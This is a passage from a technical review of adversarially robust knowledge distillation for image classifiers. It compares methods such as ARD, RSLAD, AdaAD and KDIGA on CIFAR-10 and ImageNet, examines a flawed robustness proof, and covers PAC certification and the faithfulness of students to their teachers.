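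RSLAD's training step differs from ARD's in its attack, which searches for the x′ that maximizes KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′)). Its second loss term trains the student to match the teacher on the clean image, whereas ARD uses the label. With α = 1, the attack and the parameter update use the same loss, so RSLAD is exactly the min-max problem of adversarial training with soft labels.

The new attack can select very different images. Suppose the teacher's confidences are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ball contains two candidates for x′. On one, the student's confidences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so it misclassifies the image. On the other, they are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, so it is correct but far too confident.

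| Student's confidences on the candidate | Cross-entropy with the true label | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Of two candidate images, ARD's attack would select the one the student misclassifies, while RSLAD's would select the one on which the student is more confident than its teacher. RSLAD therefore also corrects this overconfidence.

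AdaAD evaluates both networks on the attacked image. Its attack and its loss use the same quantity:

KL(teacher(x′) ‖ student(x′))

In each AdaAD training step, PGD starts near the clean image and moves to where the teacher and student disagree most, and the student then learns to match the teacher's confidences at that point. AdaAD can also include a clean-image term, but Lee and Chung report that its weight is zero in practice. Every step of the attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher, which takes a lot of compute when the teacher is large. Lee and Chung made the attack nearly four times faster by replacing the teacher with a linear approximation around the clean image.

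AdaAD's soft label changes with the image. If the teacher's confidences in the example fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the attacked image, the gradient on the student's logits shrinks from (−0.3, 0.3, 0) to (−0.1, 0.1, 0), because the teacher's output is now closer to the student's. A student that brought this loss to zero everywhere would copy the teacher's mistakes inside the ball and be exactly as robust as the teacher. AdaAD's aim is therefore closer to that of faithful distillation than to ARD's, and a later section compares AdaAD with faithful distillation.

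Goldblum and colleagues had tried similar changes to ARD in 2019 and rejected them. An attack that raised the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Adding a clean-image distillation term raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply lowered robust accuracy. Using the teacher's output on the attacked image lowered both. Yet RSLAD and AdaAD, which build on these ideas, usually beat ARD in later reruns, possibly because Goldblum and colleagues changed one part of ARD at a time, whereas AdaAD combines the teacher's output on the attacked image with an attack designed for it. The teachers and training settings also differ, so we cannot tell from the reruns which change matters.

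### Newer methods

A network with ordinary training classifies clean images better than a robust one, so some methods use both as teachers. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, trained a ResNet18-type student to match an ordinary WideResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images and a robust one on attacked images. The student also matched the robust teacher's internal features. Its clean accuracy was 84.08%, compared with 83.25% for the single-teacher method they started from, and its AutoAttack accuracy was nearly the same (51.69%, compared with 51.81%). When the student had less than a quarter of the teacher's parameters, robustness fell faster with two teachers than with one, which suggests that a very small network lacks the capacity to learn from both.

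ARD and RSLAD use the teacher's soft label for the clean image, and AdaAD uses its soft label for the attacked one. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages the two, so confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the clean image and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the attacked one become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its attack, adapted from an image segmentation method, gradually gives more weight to images that the student already misclassifies. A ResNet18 student scored 47.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 23.44% on CIFAR-100, both about two points higher than with the paper's own version of ARD. The exact method is somewhat unclear, because the printed loss contains only the teacher's output on the clean image.

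*Matching changes in output.* In 2025, Lee and colleagues introduced IGDM, which adds a term to an existing adversarial distillation loss. This term trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes between two copies of an image shifted in opposite directions, x + δ and x − δ. This indirectly matches the two networks' input gradients, which Shao and colleagues matched directly.

*Teacher-favourable examples.* CGARD, a method from Li and colleagues, searches the ball around each clean image for two images at once. One is an attacked image for the student. The other is a favourable image, on which the teacher is at least as confident in the true class as on the clean image. Both searches aim to increase the difference between the student's output on the attacked image and the teacher's output on the favourable one. The student then learns to match, on the attacked image, a weighted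 average of the teacher's outputs on the two images, with weights of 0.7 for the attacked image and 0.3 for the favourable one.

Li and colleagues motivate the favourable image with a bound on the teacher's margin, the distance between its logit for the true class and its next-highest logit. If no logit can change by more than L for each unit of change in the pixels, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least margin/(2L) to change the teacher's prediction. Lower cross-entropy guarantees a larger margin, so the teacher's prediction on the favourable image should be harder to change. But the bound applies only to the teacher, so the evidence for CGARD is experimental. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 scored 52.46% under AutoAttack with both parts of the mixture and about 51.8% with either part alone. Finding the favourable image first and attacking the student afterwards gave 51.01%.

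A method can also train the student on *intermediate adversarial samples*, the images PGD produces before its final one. From these, the student can learn how the teacher's confidences change as an image moves toward a decision boundary.

*Many students at once.* Mousavi and colleagues designed ProARD to save computation when each type of device needs a different student. It trains one large network whose layers can shrink in width, depth and internal size, giving more than 10¹⁹ possible students with shared weights. ProARD first trains the full network with TRADES, then uses it as the teacher for progressively smaller versions, which it trains with RSLAD's loss. Choosing the versions at random from the start instead lowered robust accuracy by up to 14 points. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that for 50 devices, ProARD needs one sixtieth of the computing time of running RSLAD separately for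 each.

The ProARD students were about as robust as networks that Mousavi and colleagues distilled individually. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet version scored 54.2% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 52.6% for a ResNet50 trained with RSLAD, and the MobileNet version scored 50.9%, compared with 50.5%. The ProARD networks had slightly more parameters. Mousavi and colleagues did not report AutoAttack scores.

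### Results under AutoAttack

The fairest comparisons come from papers that rerun several methods with the same teacher, student and training data. The table below shows such reruns by Li and colleagues, Lee and Chung, and Zou and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, both in percent. In names such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

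| Dataset | Rerun by | Teacher | Student | Adversarial training, no teacher | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 (84.75 / 54.33) | ResNet18 | 82.50 / 48.04 | 83.29 / 50.01 | 82.98 / 51.49 | 84.28 / 52.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 (84.75 / 54.33) | MobileNetV2 | 79.99 / 45.11 | 81.80 / 48.67 | 83.11 / 50.28 | 83.86 / 49.95 |
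| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Chung | WideResNet-34-20 (86.03 / 57.71) | ResNet18 | 84.27 / 40.85 | 85.57 / 48.78 | 84.12 / 50.58 | 85.10 / 52.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Chung | WideResNet-94-16 (93.68 / 73.71) | ResNet18 | 84.27 / 40.85 | 84.63 / 41.66 | 84.28 / 44.42 | 85.07 / 44.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and Chung | WideResNet-94-16 (93.68 / 73.71) | MobileNetV2 | 83.52 / 41.54 | 83.66 / 41.24 | 83.22 / 42.56 | 84.42 / 43.01 |
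| CIFAR-10 | Zou and colleagues | ResNet56 (scores not reported) | ResNet18 | 81.33 / 46.63 | 84.01 / 45.78 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 (59.40 / 29.19) | ResNet18 | 57.52 / 24.68 | 58.44 / 26.42 | 56.55 / 28.00 | 58.91 / 27.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Li and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 (59.40 / 29.19) | MobileNetV2 | 56.00 / 23.25 | 57.25 / 26.02 | 56.78 / 26.94 | 57.95 / 25.55 |
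| CIFAR-100 | Lee and Chung | WideResNet-70-16 (75.22 / 42.66) | ResNet18 | 56.17 / 18.66 | 58.13 / 20.84 | 56.68 / 22.66 | 58.57 / 23.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Zou and colleagues | ResNet56 (scores not reported) | ResNet18 | 58.59 / 20.85 | 59.50 / 21.54 | – | – |

RSLAD's advantage over ARD is the most consistent result in the comparison. Its student was more robust in all eight rows that include both methods, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Lee and Chung also distilled 15 different teachers into a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and RSLAD beat ARD with every teacher, by 2.4 points on average.

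It is less certain whether RSLAD or AdaAD is more robust. AdaAD was more robust with all 15 of Lee and Chung's teachers, by 1.5 points on average, but RSLAD was ahead in three of Li and colleagues' four settings. AdaAD had higher clean accuracy in all eight rows, so it may still be the better choice where the two are equally robust. IGDM matched or slightly exceeded AdaAD's robustness with each of Lee and Chung's teachers.

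Where the teacher's score is known, no student in the table is more robust than its teacher. The best CIFAR-10 student of Li and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 kept 96% of its teacher's AutoAttack accuracy, while the best student of the WideResNet-94-16, the most robust teacher, kept 60%. All of that teacher's students in the table were also less robust than a ResNet18 or MobileNetV2 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which scored about 46.5%.

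Small differences between methods may be noise. Lee and Chung trained each student in the table's WideResNet-94-16 rows three times, and the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy reached 0.6 points. CGARD beat the best competing method by 0.44 to 0.72 points in each of Li and colleagues' four settings, but they don't report how much results varied between runs. Leading in all four settings makes pure chance less likely, though on CIFAR-10 the lead came with a loss of about one point of clean accuracy.

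### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Robust accuracy can depend heavily on details outside the distillation method. All three papers report results for an adversarially trained ResNet18 with no teacher, attacked with AutoAttack at the same radius on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 48.04% in one paper, 46.63% in another and 40.85% in the third. The 7.19-point difference between the highest and lowest results is larger than nearly all the gaps between methods in the table.

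The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the network that researchers test, probably explains much of this gap. Robust test accuracy often peaks partway through training and then falls, a problem known as robust overfitting. Lee and Chung trained for 200 epochs and found that the peak usually came around epoch 100 to 110. For RSLAD students of four teachers, robust accuracy under PGD then fell by 0.15 to 7.01 points before training ended. Their adversarially trained ResNet18 has the highest clean accuracy and lowest robust accuracy of the three, as one would expect of a network tested at the end of training. A paper that reports the best checkpoint will therefore show higher scores for the same method, and those scores will also be too optimistic if the checkpoint was chosen using the test images.

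The choice of attack can change how methods rank as well as their scores. In Zou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ARD beat adversarial training under 20-step PGD (50.71% to 49.68%) but lost to it under AutoAttack (45.78% to 46.63%). Li and colleagues' ResNet18 ARD student scored 53.65% under PGD and 50.01% under AutoAttack. The original ARD results and the ProARD results are not comparable with the figures in the table because they were measured without AutoAttack.

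The choice of teacher affects a student's robustness even more than the choice of method. Lee and Chung used ARD to train the same student model from 15 different teachers, with the same training settings, and the students' AutoAttack scores ranged from 40.64% to 50.82%. This ten-point range is more than twice the average gain from replacing ARD with AdaAD. A new method can therefore look better than an old one simply because the teacher chosen for the comparison suits it.

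Teachers also differ in their training data. Several of Lee and Chung's teachers trained on images beyond the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, including synthetic images from diffusion models. Their students train only on the original images, but the teachers' soft labels carry information from the extra ones. A baseline trained only on the true labels lacks that information, so the performance gap between it and the distilled student reflects the value of the extra data as well as that of distillation.

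## Can it be proved that robustness passes between teacher and student?

Two groups have tried to prove that robustness passes between teacher and student. Shao and colleagues argue that a student that matches both the teacher's outputs and its input gradients should be at least as robust as the teacher, but their proof has a gap that matters whenever there are more than two classes. In *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024) instead infer the teacher's robustness from the student's. Their student must be small enough for a verifier to handle, which makes it far smaller than the students in the previous sections.

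### Input gradient alignment

Shao and colleagues call their method KDIGA, for knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment. Its loss for a clean image x of true class y is:

λ₁ · CE(student(x), y) + λ₂ · T² · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)) + λ₃ · ‖∇ₓCE(student(x), y) − ∇ₓCE(teacher(x), y)‖₂

The first two terms are standard distillation. The third is the Euclidean distance between the two networks' input gradients, ∇ₓCE, which measure how quickly the loss changes with each colour value.

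Matching the gradients constrains the student near x because, for a small change d to the pixels, the loss is approximately linear:

CE(x + d) ≈ CE(x) + d · ∇ₓCE(x)

If the two networks have the same loss and the same input gradient at x, their losses stay close for small d. How small d has to be depends on how sharply the two functions curve.

In the one-dimensional example from the section on clean-image distillation, where the teacher computed x, the student matched it at four whole-number training points but had a slope of about 20 there instead of 1. KDIGA would penalise that difference. It would not penalise this student:

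student(x) = x − 3 sin²(πx)

This student's score and slope match the teacher's at all four training points. Starting from x = 1, an attacker must move the input by about 0.18 to change this student's prediction, compared with 0.05 for the earlier student and 1 for the teacher.

KDIGA needs no attack during training. Each step works as follows.

1. Run a batch of clean images through both networks and compute each network's cross-entropy with the true labels.
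2. Backpropagate each loss to the pixels to get the two input gradients.
3. Compute the three-term loss.
4. Update the student's parameters, which means differentiating its input gradient a second time.

This takes a few extra passes through the networks, whereas ARD runs ten steps of PGD on every batch. Shao and colleagues give no training times to show how large the saving is. On ImageNet, ARD trained very slowly in their setting, and they could not get it to converge.

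### The claim that a perfect student is as robust as its teacher

In Proposition 1, Shao and colleagues state that if the teacher's predicted class is constant within radius ε of every image in the dataset, so is that of a "perfect student", one whose total KDIGA loss is zero on every image. (They write the radius as δ. Their printed definition covers only changes that brighten pixels, but the same argument works for changes that darken them.) They also assume that both networks are linear across the whole region in which the teacher is robust.

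In the following proof from the paper's appendix, pᵢ is the confidence in class i and gᵢ is the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels.

1. No term of the loss can be negative, so a total of zero means that all three terms are zero. The student therefore has the same confidences and the same input gradient as the teacher.
2. The input gradient of the cross-entropy equals Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ − g_y.
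3. Let hᵢ be the teacher's gᵢ minus the student's. Because the confidences are equal, matching input gradients give Σᵢ pᵢhᵢ − h_y = 0.
4. Shao and colleagues conclude that every hᵢ is zero, so each of the student's logits has the same gradient as the teacher's.
5. Two linear functions with the same value and gradient at x are equal throughout the region. The student therefore predicts the same class as the teacher everywhere in it, and that class is constant.

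Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. The cross-entropy is zero only if the confidence in the true class is exactly 1, which a softmax approaches but never reaches. In that limit all the other confidences are zero, so the equation in step 3 reduces to 0 = 0 and holds for any hᵢ. The appendix assumes this does not happen, although a loss of zero requires it. Removing the true-label term from the loss would solve this problem, because a perfect student would then only have to match the teacher's confidences, which are always below 1.

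Step 4 would still be wrong for three or more classes. The equation fixes one weighted sum of the hᵢ for each pixel, and the separate terms can cancel. In the following example the image has a single pixel and both networks' logits are exactly linear:

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences at x, both networks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight of each logit's gradient in the input gradient | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
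| Teacher's logit gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's logit gradients | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Teacher's confidences after the pixel rises by 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Student's confidences after the pixel rises by 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The student's input gradient is 0.2 · 40 − 0.2 · 40 = 0, the same as the teacher's, so the distillation and alignment terms are both zero. The teacher is robust at every radius because its confidences never change, but an input change slightly smaller than 8/255 makes the student predict class 2.

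With two classes, the proof works once the label term is removed. The two weights are equal and opposite, so both logits' gradients must differ from the teacher's by the same amount, and a shift common to all the logits doesn't change the confidences. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, one equation per pixel is too few to determine nine independent differences. Aligning the input gradients for every possible label, instead of only the true one, would close this gap in the proof. But it would take about ten backward passes per network on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet, so KDIGA would lose its advantage in compute.

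The linearity assumption is also demanding. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the proof needs the whole ball to lie inside one linear piece of each network. Shao, Yi and colleagues concede in a later workshop version of the paper, *How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?*, that local linearity is "not necessarily true". They suggest choosing a robust teacher, because adversarially trained networks tend to be closer to linear around each image.

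Even a repaired proposition would cover only the images on which the student matches its teacher exactly. A student that does so on the whole training set can still differ from its teacher on a new image, so the proposition could not certify the student on test images.

### A bound without the assumptions

Proposition 2 drops both assumptions and measures how far each network is from linear. The local linearity measure (LLM) of a network f is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the ball:

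LLM(f, x, ε) = max over d in the ball of |CE(f(x + d), y) − CE(f(x), y) − d · ∇ₓCE(f(x), y)|

For any student and teacher, however trained, and any d in the ball, Shao and colleagues prove that the difference between the two losses,

|CE(student(x + d), y) − CE(teacher(x + d), y)|,

is at most the sum of these terms:

- the student's LLM and the teacher's LLM;
- the two networks' cross-entropies on the clean image;
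- ε times the norm of the difference between their input gradients.

The proof splits each network's loss at x + d into its clean loss, the linear change and an error no larger than the local linearity measure (LLM), then bounds the difference between teacher and student in each part separately. The resulting bound is looser than necessary because it uses the sum of the two clean losses where their difference would be enough.

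When each pixel can change by up to ε, the bound uses the sum of the absolute gradient differences, but Shao and colleagues report the Euclidean distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, the sum is up to 55 times larger, so the gradient term for the KDIGA student at radius 8/255 is between 0.02 and 1.02.

Shao and colleagues measured the student's terms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. All the students are MobileNetV2 networks, and all but the first learned from a TRADES WideResNet. The last column gives robust accuracy on the full test set under 20 steps of PGD:

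| Training method | LLM at 4/255 | LLM at 8/255 | Clean cross-entropy | Gradient distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 12.413 | 21.691 | 0.364 | 4.099 | 0.00% |
| Standard distillation | 5.960 | 10.286 | 0.218 | 1.958 | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | 2.561 | 4.914 | 0.235 | 0.587 | 17.81% |
| ARD | 1.326 | 3.034 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 20.73% |
| KDIGA and ARD, gradients matched on clean images | 1.081 | 2.421 | 0.228 | 0.339 | 25.85% |
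| KDIGA and ARD, gradients matched on attacked images | 1.107 | 2.442 | 0.285 | 0.377 | 27.50% |

The LLM tracks robustness well. Students with lower values have higher robust accuracy, except for the two combined methods, whose LLMs are almost equal.

The bound is far too loose to serve as a guarantee, though. Cross-entropy is a negative logarithm, so if two losses differ by 4.914, the true-class confidences differ by a factor of e^4.914, or about 136. If the teacher's confidence in the true class were 0.7 on some attacked image, the KDIGA student's could be as low as 0.005. The other terms loosen the bound further. Even the lowest LLM at 8/255, 2.421, allows a factor of 11, which would reduce 0.7 to 0.06, below the 0.1 expected from random guessing among ten classes.

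A small difference in loss would not always be enough either, because cross-entropy depends only on the confidence in the true class. Suppose class 1 is correct, the teacher's confidences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the student's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are identical, but only the teacher predicts class 1. Equal losses guarantee the same prediction only when the confidence in the true class is above one half, because no other class can then exceed it. Faithfulness, discussed in the next section, avoids this problem by limiting the difference in every class's confidence.

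The bound therefore certifies a correct prediction only if the teacher's loss plus the bound is below ln 2 (about 0.69). A teacher with a confidence of 0.7 throughout the ball has a loss of 0.36, so the terms of the bound must total less than 0.33. The KDIGA student's LLM alone is more than 14 times that limit, and even the smallest LLM at 4/255 is three times the limit. These values summarise many images, so the bound may be tighter on some of them. But the LLM is a maximum over a ball, which an ordinary search can only underestimate.

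A network can have a high LLM even when its logits are perfectly linear. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct logit's lead falls linearly from 5 to −5 as the attacker moves across the ball. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.07. The LLM is then about 4.9, almost the same as the KDIGA student's. Much of the looseness may therefore come from measuring closeness with cross-entropy.

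To certify a student, an engineer has to run a verifier on the student itself. Robust teachers can help train students that are easier to verify, as in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which a later section covers.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Without attacking any images during training, KDIGA raised the student's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 5.97% with standard distillation to 17.81%, and clean accuracy rose slightly to 93.03%. Shao and colleagues call the robust accuracy comparable to ARD's 20.73%, but the two methods are similar only near that radius. At 4/255, ARD scored 49.49% and KDIGA 30.16%.

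The comparison also puts ARD at a disadvantage. Shao and colleagues wanted high clean accuracy, so they gave the true label and the soft labels equal weight in every method. They acknowledge that ARD is more robust without the label term. Without it, Goldblum and colleagues reached 50.42% robust accuracy with a TRADES WideResNet teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, although clean accuracy was nine points lower than in Shao and colleagues' ARD run.

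The two methods seem to complement each other. The best combination attacks the student as ARD does, then matches both the teacher's outputs and its input gradients on the attacked image. It scored 27.50%, about seven points above ARD alone, with a clean accuracy of 90.67%.

The workshop version reports 25.35% for KDIGA instead of 17.81%, after changes to the training schedule and the weight of the gradient term. Clean accuracy is 93.03% in both versions, and the LLM measurements are also unchanged, so they probably describe the earlier network.

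That version also introduces iterative self-distillation, in which each KDIGA student becomes the teacher for the next round. The first teacher is an ordinary MobileNetV2 with no robustness. After six rounds, the student correctly classified 94.43% of clean images and 50.77% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. This would be remarkable, since the student matches the best ARD student in robustness and beats it by almost 12 points in clean accuracy. Proposition 1 could not explain the result, because it guarantees only that a student is at least as robust as its teacher, and the first teacher has no robustness.

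This is probably because PGD fails on these networks. Shao and colleagues write in an appendix that plain KDIGA and iterative self-distillation resist gradient attacks such as PGD but remain vulnerable to AutoAttack. The PGD scores for KDIGA on CIFAR-10 therefore overstate its robustness by an unknown amount.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a one-step attack to training, reusing the input gradient that KDIGA already computes. After 15 epochs, a ResNet18-type student of a robust WideResNet reached 75.54% clean accuracy and 41.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. In Li and colleagues' rerun, ResNet18 students trained with RSLAD and AdaAD scored over 51% under AutoAttack, though with a different teacher. Shao and colleagues did not train the same network with the one-step attack alone, so it is unclear how much gradient alignment contributed.

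### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues used AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and 0.01 is about two and a half levels.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 68.7% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 teacher, adversarial training | 63.1% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
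| Its ResNet18 student | 54.2% | 45.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| Its vision transformer student | 77.7% | 65.3% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| Vision transformer teacher, ordinary training | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Its ResNet18 student | 60.0% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The ResNet18 student of the robust ResNet50 kept 97% of its teacher's robust accuracy at radius 0.001, 75% at 0.003, 55% at 0.005 and 13% at 0.01. This decline is expected from matching gradients at the clean image, since the linear approximation gets worse with distance. The workshop version describes radii 0.001 and 0.003 as too small for a practical test of robustness.

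The ResNet18 student gained robustness but also lost 14 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. KDIGA had raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but in that case Shao and colleagues gave the gradient term about a hundredth of the weight it had for the ResNet18 student.

The vision transformer student did better on clean images because Shao and colleagues started with a fully trained network and fine-tuned it with KDIGA. Its clean accuracy stayed the same, and its accuracy at radius 0.003 rose from 6.0% to 32.6%.

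A vision transformer with only ordinary training produced a ResNet18 student that was far more robust at 0.003 than the transformer was. The extra robustness cannot have come from the teacher, so gradient alignment must also regularise the student. The transformer's input gradients may be smaller than those an ordinary ResNet18 would learn, in which case matching them would flatten the student's loss around each image.

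### From a verified student to its teacher

Large networks are the hardest to verify, so Indri and colleagues study how a proof that a small student is robust can become a guarantee about its large teacher. They distill the teacher into the student while aligning the two networks' gradients. Assuming that a verifier can prove the student globally robust, they derive a sample complexity, the number of examples distillation needs for the guarantee to carry over to the teacher.

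The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The property may fail on a small share of inputs, and there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. It is therefore weaker than a verifier's proof, which has no exceptions.

Global robustness covers all possible inputs, rather than only those near particular test images. No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because a small perturbation can change the class of inputs near a decision boundary. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) therefore requires robustness only where the network is confident. It defines a classifier as globally robust for a radius r and a threshold κ if every input with a top confidence of at least κ keeps its class throughout radius r.

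The main obstacle for the distillation approach is the size of the student. Blohm and colleagues write that existing methods for verifying global robustness, including that of Indri and colleagues, work only for networks with hundreds of parameters. MobileNetV2, the usual small student in robust distillation, has 2.3 million. A student with a few hundred parameters would probably imitate a CIFAR-10 teacher poorly, and we could then learn little about the teacher from a proof about the student. Gradient matching is also insufficient if it compares only the gradients of the true-label loss. The counterexample to Proposition 1 shows that two networks can then match perfectly at a point and still behave differently close to it.

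Blohm and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the distillation paper, dropped the student altogether. They sample inputs and test the large network directly:

1. Draw s independent images from the data distribution.
2. For each image, record the network's top confidence and the distance to the nearest image that the network puts in a different class. A verifier or an attack supplies this distance, and they call either one a robustness oracle.
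3. Choose a radius r and a threshold κ, and check whether any sampled image is a counterexample, with a confidence of at least κ and a distance below r.
4. If there is none, conclude that counterexamples are rare in the whole distribution.

Step 4 works because a large enough random sample almost certainly includes a member of every set of counterexamples that has more than a small probability. Each such set depends on only two numbers, r and κ, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or parameters. Let τ be the largest probability that counterexamples may have, and β the accepted chance that the whole guarantee is wrong. Their theorem requires:

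s ≥ (2 / (τ ln 2)) · [ln(2/β) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sτ/8))]

If the sample contains no counterexample, then with probability at least 1 − β, the share of confident inputs that are less robust than r is below τ/m, where m is a lower bound, estimated from the same sample, on how often the network's confidence reaches κ. With τ and β both at 1%, the sample must contain about 7,040 images. If m is at least 20%, then with probability at least 99%, fewer than 5% of confident inputs are counterexamples. The same sample supports this conclusion simultaneously for every radius r and every threshold κ that the network's confidence reaches often enough.

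The theorem assumes that the images are drawn independently from the distribution the network will be used on, so it gives no protection against an attacker who picks unusual starting images. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the oracle. If the oracle is an attack, it may miss the nearest adversarial example and overestimate the distance, in which case the guarantee covers only examples that this attack can find. A complete verifier would give true distances, but it would have to run on the large network about 7,000 times, and the point of verifying a small student was to avoid that computation.

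## What does it mean for a student to be faithful to its teacher?

Robust accuracy compares each network's predictions under attack with the true labels, not with the other network's predictions. A student and its teacher can therefore both score well under attack and still behave differently near the same image. Lamb and colleagues illustrate this with an MNIST image of a 3 and a student that learned from a robust teacher by standard distillation. Both networks classify the image as a 3 with similar, high confidence. But the researchers found an altered version within a radius of 0.1 that the teacher still classifies as a 3 and the student classifies as an 8. On another altered version, both networks predict 3 but with very different confidence.

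If both networks classify an image correctly everywhere in its ball, they agree on its class, but their confidences can still be far apart. The teacher might give the correct digit 0.95 throughout the ball while the student gives it 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Both count as robust on that image, but the difference matters if a device acts on the confidence, for example by referring a case to a person whenever the top confidence falls below 0.8.

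### Disagreement, faithfulness and relative calibration

An adversarial disagreement example is an image on which teacher and student predict the same class, although they predict different classes on another image in the ball around it. The definition does not involve the true label, so both networks may be wrong about the original image. Distillation agreement is the share of test images for which the two networks predict the same class as each other on every image in the ball.

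Lamb and colleagues' formula for the set of disagreement examples contains a misprint. The printed condition is that the ball contains an image x′ for which the two predicted classes are equal, but according to their text the classes should differ. Every image lies in its own ball, so the printed condition holds for every image on which the networks agree. Taken literally, the formula would make distillation agreement zero for every teacher and student.

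Faithfulness compares the confidences themselves. A student is (ε, δ)-faithful to its teacher around an image x if, for every x′ in the ball of radius ε and every class i:

|teacherᵢ(x′) − studentᵢ(x′)| ≤ δ

If the teacher's confidences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest difference is 0.2. The smallest δ that works for the whole ball, written δ*, is the largest such difference anywhere in it, and lies between 0 and 1. Relative calibration is how close the student's confidences are to the teacher's, as measured by δ*. With a δ of 0.05, the student can differ from its teacher on the 0.8 referral rule only where the teacher's top confidence is between 0.75 and 0.85.

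Pinsker's inequality connects δ to the KL divergence that distillation minimises. It implies that the teacher's and student's confidence in any class can differ by at most √(KL/2). In the example above, the divergence is about 0.085, which gives a limit of 0.206; the actual difference is 0.2. If the divergence at temperature 1 stayed below 0.02 everywhere in the ball, δ* would be at most 0.1. But a low training loss shows only that the divergence is small on average at the images used in training.

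### When the student must predict the same class

A small enough δ also settles the student's predicted class. Suppose that, at some image in the ball, the teacher's confidence tₖ in its predicted class exceeds its confidence tⱼ in every other class by more than 2δ. Faithfulness means that the student's confidence sₖ is at least tₖ − δ and that each sⱼ is at most tⱼ + δ. Subtracting gives:

sₖ − sⱼ ≥ (tₖ − tⱼ) − 2δ > 0

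The student therefore also predicts class k. If the teacher's lead exceeds 2δ throughout the ball, the two networks agree throughout it. Their prediction is also constant across the ball, because confidences change continuously, so a switch of classes would require a tie somewhere, and the teacher's lead rules that out. If the shared prediction is correct, the student is robust on that image.

For example, if the teacher's lead never falls below 0.65 in the ball, δ must be below 0.325 to guarantee that the student predicts the same class. At exactly 0.325, the student's top two classes could tie, as when the teacher's confidences are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student's are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05. A softmax lead is always less than 1, so a δ of 0.5 or more can never guarantee the same prediction.

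Certifying a student's robustness this way takes a lot of computation, because it requires both a proven δ and a proven lower limit on the teacher's lead, and the second needs a verifier that can handle the larger network. Running the verifier on the student alone would be simpler. The reason to compute δ is to learn about the confidences, which a robustness certificate does not cover.

### Faithful but fragile, robust but unfaithful

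A student that is faithful to a fragile teacher is also fragile, because it gives the same wrong answer wherever an attack makes the teacher favour a wrong class by more than 2δ. A student that is much more robust than its teacher therefore cannot be faithful to it. For example, Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to train a much more robust student from a non-robust teacher, so the two networks must have given different answers near many images.

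Robustness also does not imply faithfulness when the teacher is robust. Lamb and colleagues distilled a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with several methods, including ARD and RSLAD:

| Radius | Measure | ARD student | RSLAD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Robust accuracy | 60% | 59% |
| 4/255 | Distillation agreement | 67% | 76% |
| 4/255 | Average largest confidence difference found | 0.242 | 0.226 |
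| 8/255 | Robust accuracy | 53% | 48% |
| 8/255 | Distillation agreement | 61% | 62% |
| 8/255 | Average largest confidence difference found | 0.317 | 0.291 |

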